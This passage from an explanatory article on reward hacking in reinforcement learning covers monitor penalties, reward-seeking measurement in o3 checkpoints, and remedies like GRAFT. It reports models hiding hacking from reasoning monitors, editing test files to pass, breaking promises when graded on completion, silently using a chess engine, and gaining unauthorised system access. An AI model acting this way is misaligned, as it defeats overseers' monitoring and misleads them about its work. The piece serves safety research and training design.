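
All of this evidence comes from one robot and one continuous series of training runs, so it can't show how common such mistakes are. But the arguments about averaging and timing are mathematical, so they apply to any evaluation built the same way.

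### When a detector becomes part of the reward

A designer who has built a program to detect an exploit will be tempted to subtract a penalty whenever it finds one. The training reward then becomes

h(y) − c · m(y)

where m(y) is 1 if the monitor flags the rollout y and 0 otherwise, and c is the size of the penalty. The policy can now raise its reward by giving up the exploit or by using versions of it that the monitor misses. The update favours whichever earns more, so the monitor's mistakes matter in the same way as any other mistakes in the reward.

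For a made-up example, suppose that 90% of rollouts are honest attempts and 10% are hacks. Honest attempts earn 0.6 on average and hacks earn 1. The monitor flags 95% of the hacks and no honest attempts, and the penalty is 1. The table uses the same update rule as the three-answer example, with s again measuring how much training has accumulated:

| s | Hacks without a penalty | Hacks with the penalty | Rollouts flagged with the penalty |
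| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 45% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 86% | 23% | 0.02% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 94% | about 0% |

At first, the penalty cuts hacks by more than half. Later, hacks come to dominate anyway, and the monitor flags almost none of them. A larger penalty wouldn't change this, because it would still apply only to flagged hacks. Dropping flagged rollouts from training doesn't solve the problem either, since the missed hacks still receive full reward.

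In 2025, OpenAI used a language model to monitor another model's written reasoning. According to *CoT Monitoring*, this can detect reward hacking in programming tasks far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone, even when the monitor is the weaker model. Adding the monitor to the reward improved the trained model when optimisation was light, but under stronger optimisation the model learned to hide its intent. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes more generally that designers should never train a model on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour.

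#### The Gemini run

Google later observed a similar effect by accident, when a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning during a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that the frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end.

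These percentages measure different things, so they are easier to compare as numbers of hacks. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, in line with the features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. On this estimate, silent hacks rose from 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned fell by only 10%, from 89 to 80. A designer who counted suspicious words would have seen a 61% improvement while hacking increased.

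Google also compared this with a similar run that hid the reasoning from the scoring process. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the change, although the comparison covers only two runs.

Leaving a model's reasoning out of the reward keeps that reasoning useful for detecting divergence, but the reasoning may still omit signs of it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training, before any safety training. On tasks designed to test for reward-seeking, two of these versions discussed how their answers would be graded in 30–32% of rollouts, but aimed their final action at the grader in 39–42%, so in some rollouts the action was the only sign. OpenAI, in joint work with Apollo Research, a group that tests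 models for deceptive behaviour, likewise warns that reasoning about oversight may stop being visible in the text as training continues.

### How a learned exploit affects other behaviour

An exploit would be a limited problem if it only lowered performance on the task where the policy learned it. The best-known evidence that the damage can spread is Anthropic's November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. As Højmark and colleagues summarise it, training a model on open reward hacking made it misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training. One explanation is that the model learns to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task. (A grader here is the automated process that scores a model's outputs.)

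Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this tendency reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking. The circling boat hacked its reward without seeking it, because it had no concept of a reward function. A language model that decides not to write fake solutions because a grader would probably catch them is seeking reward without hacking. Its behaviour is fine, so no measure of task performance would reveal a problem, but it might behave differently if it believed nobody was checking.

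#### Measuring reward-seeking

Since good behaviour can have either cause, Højmark and colleagues change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour follows. They take two ways of writing the same Python code, such as loops and list comprehensions, and proceed in three steps:

1. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. They then fine-tune a copy of the model on these documents.
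2. They fine-tune another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often each uses comprehensions.

If R₁ and R₂ are the rates of comprehensions in the first and second copy, the result is

gap = log[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − log[R₂/(1 − R₂)]

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows users. Describing only the grader's preference wouldn't work, because a model that wants to help users might assume that users share that preference.

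To validate the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

Among four versions of o3 from different points in its training, later versions followed the grader more strongly when its preferences conflicted with a fictional EU law or with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership. This result is an average across 14 sets of programming tasks. The versions differed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader. These other conflicts serve as a control, because a model that had only become better at absorbing the documents should have responded to them more strongly in every conflict.

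A test of honesty gave more worrying results. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
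| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. The belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

#### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks. Both had learned to pass the tests by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the original gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 33 percentage points, while the version that had learned to edit tests shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, the average shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models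 had learned something broader than how to edit them.

This doesn't prove that the hacking was responsible, because the models were compared with themselves before the extra reinforcement learning, and the o3 results suggest that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking by itself. Separating the effect of hacking from that of the extra training would require models trained for equally long on tests they couldn't edit. The o3 evidence also comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

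The researchers suggest that a designer could treat a sudden rise in the gap as a sign that the reward favours unintended behaviour. This would be valuable because the designer wouldn't need to know the exploit in advance. But each measurement needs at least two fine-tuned copies of the model, and no one has yet shown that the method detects hacking during a run. A small gap also doesn't prove that a model isn't seeking reward, because the documents may have failed to change the model's beliefs.

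Some recent incidents outside training look similar. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. We would expect a policy to behave this way if training had rewarded results regardless of method, though the incidents alone can't establish the cause.

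### How often current models cheat

Recent measurements disagree, partly because they use different tasks. Højmark and colleagues report that when the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it found the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

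A lower rate of detected cheating can mean less cheating or less detection. To tell which, an evaluator needs a detector that the developer hasn't used in training, and should apply it to both the old and new models.

The wording of the task can also change the rate. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that the test would measure its ability to play chess, and gave it an environment where it could run a strong chess program. Astra used the program in all 20 attempts, winning 19 games and drawing one, and never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out through its own reasoning. In five attempts with this definition, Astra lost without ever using the program.

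Hoang argues that the original wording was ambiguous, since developers train these models to use tools. That is a fair point about the test, although Astra's silence about the program fits less well with an innocent misunderstanding. Five attempts are enough to show that the definition made a difference, but not that it solved the problem, because a model that cheats 45% of the time has a 5% chance of not cheating in any of them.

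### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Evidence that it works | Main cost | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repair the reward | Good when the designer knows the cause | Finding the cause, then more training | The policy finds the next flaw |
| Go back to an earlier checkpoint | Indirect | The training done since then | The exploit returns if the reward is unchanged |
| Reframe the instruction | One small test, and partial success in training | A few lines of text | The behaviour survives in other contexts |
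| Penalise detected hacks | Good early in training, poor later | Running a monitor on every rollout | The monitor stops working |
| Confine the update to removable parameters | Good in small models | A monitor and extra parameters | Unknown results in large training runs |

#### Repairing the reward

Bora's robot crept forward when it was supposed to stand still. The reward for matching the commanded speed of zero was exp(−v²/σ²), where v is the actual speed and σ is 0.5 m/s. This function is almost flat near zero and still gives 85% of its maximum at 0.2 m/s, so any small advantage to moving makes the robot drift. If moving makes balancing easier and so adds 0.5 to the reward per m/s, for instance, the total reward is highest at about 0.06 m/s. Adding a penalty of 1.5 per m/s makes standing still the best choice again. After Bora added a penalty like this, the measured drift was only 0.01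 to 0.04 m/s.

A failure can have a cause other than the reward, so a designer should check that the target is achievable before adding more reward terms. Bora tried to teach a robot to lift a leg by rewarding it for copying a hand-written motion. In the lifted pose, the robot's centre of mass was 21 cm to the side of its supporting foot, so it would have fallen over. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting positions and the exploration. Each improved the quantity it targeted, but none got the robot onto one leg. Leaning the supporting leg by about 20 degrees made the pose possible, and the lifted foot then stayed off the ground throughout playback of the corrected motion.

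#### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Repairing the reward doesn't immediately remove what the policy has already learned, so it often makes sense to resume training from a checkpoint saved before the exploit became common. The early version of o3 responded much less to beliefs about its grader than the late one did, which suggests that going back can also undo some reward-seeking. This evidence is indirect because Højmark and colleagues didn't resume training from the early version with a better reward.

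An exploit may have begun to spread before the checkpoint with the best score. In the made-up monitor example, hacks are least common overall at around s = 3.5, but the kind that the monitor misses is already more than four times as common as at the start. The designer should search old checkpoints for the specific exploit and choose one from before it began to spread.

Restoring the network's weights also may not restore the rest of the training run. In Bora's pipeline, the checkpoints didn't include the difficulty settings. When a new stage started from an old checkpoint, the top speed fell from 1.7 m/s to 1.0 m/s and didn't rise again for 2,000 updates. The terrain also became easier, so the policy got less practice at the skills it had learned most recently.

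#### Reframing the instruction

A designer can reframe an instruction to make clear that a shortcut is forbidden, as Hoang's definition did. In inoculation prompting, the designer instead tells the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. The model still learns the shortcut, but using it no longer means disobeying, so the model should be less likely to learn to disobey in general.

Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere. They cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues that found common interventions of this kind can hide misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. Inoculation also doesn't improve performance on the original task, because the policy still uses the shortcut. It is easy enough to be worth trying when a designer can't repair the reward in time, but the designer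 should also test the policy with prompts that don't mention permission to use the shortcut.

#### Penalties and removable parameters

Reward-seeking is another reason to be cautious about penalties. If a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, penalising a behaviour may teach it only that this grader penalises it. Højmark and colleagues consider this likely for capable models but haven't shown it directly. A designer who does use a penalty should also run a second, different detector that doesn't affect the reward, so that some evidence remains if the first one fails.

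*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAFT, a method that uses a monitor without adding its output to the reward. GRAFT gives the network a small set of extra parameters. When the monitor flags a rollout, the resulting update can change only these parameters, which the designer deletes after training.

GRAFT can also remove hacks that the monitor misses, likely because the extra parameters learn hacking in general from the flagged examples, which reduces the training pressure on the rest of the network to learn it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026), the paper accompanying GRAFT, tested models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters in environments where penalties taught the policy to hack undetected. Deleting the extra parameters reduced or stopped the hacking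 while keeping the improvement on the task. In a related test, a 32-billion-parameter model learned from recorded rollouts of stronger models without picking up the hacking that some of the rollouts contained. The monitors in these experiments were simple, so it isn't clear how well GRAFT works when a policy's hacks are more varied.

Another option is to monitor the network's internal activity. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) built a monitor from an early checkpoint of a programming model, without training it on examples of the model's own hacks. It still detected hacking after reinforcement learning had made hacking more common. Qu also used the monitor's internal representation to steer the model away from hacks, while it was writing answers and during training. Training with this steering produced more honest solutions than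 training without it. But using the monitor only for detection avoids a problem that steered training shares with penalties, which is that the policy may learn to hack in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

For most runs, the best first step is to repair the reward and resume from a checkpoint where the exploit was still rare. The designer then needs to check that the repair worked. If 300 random rollouts contain no hacks, the true rate could still be about 1%, which was enough for answer C to take over in the three-answer example. A short training run is a stronger test, because an exploit that still earns extra reward will become more common and easier to find.
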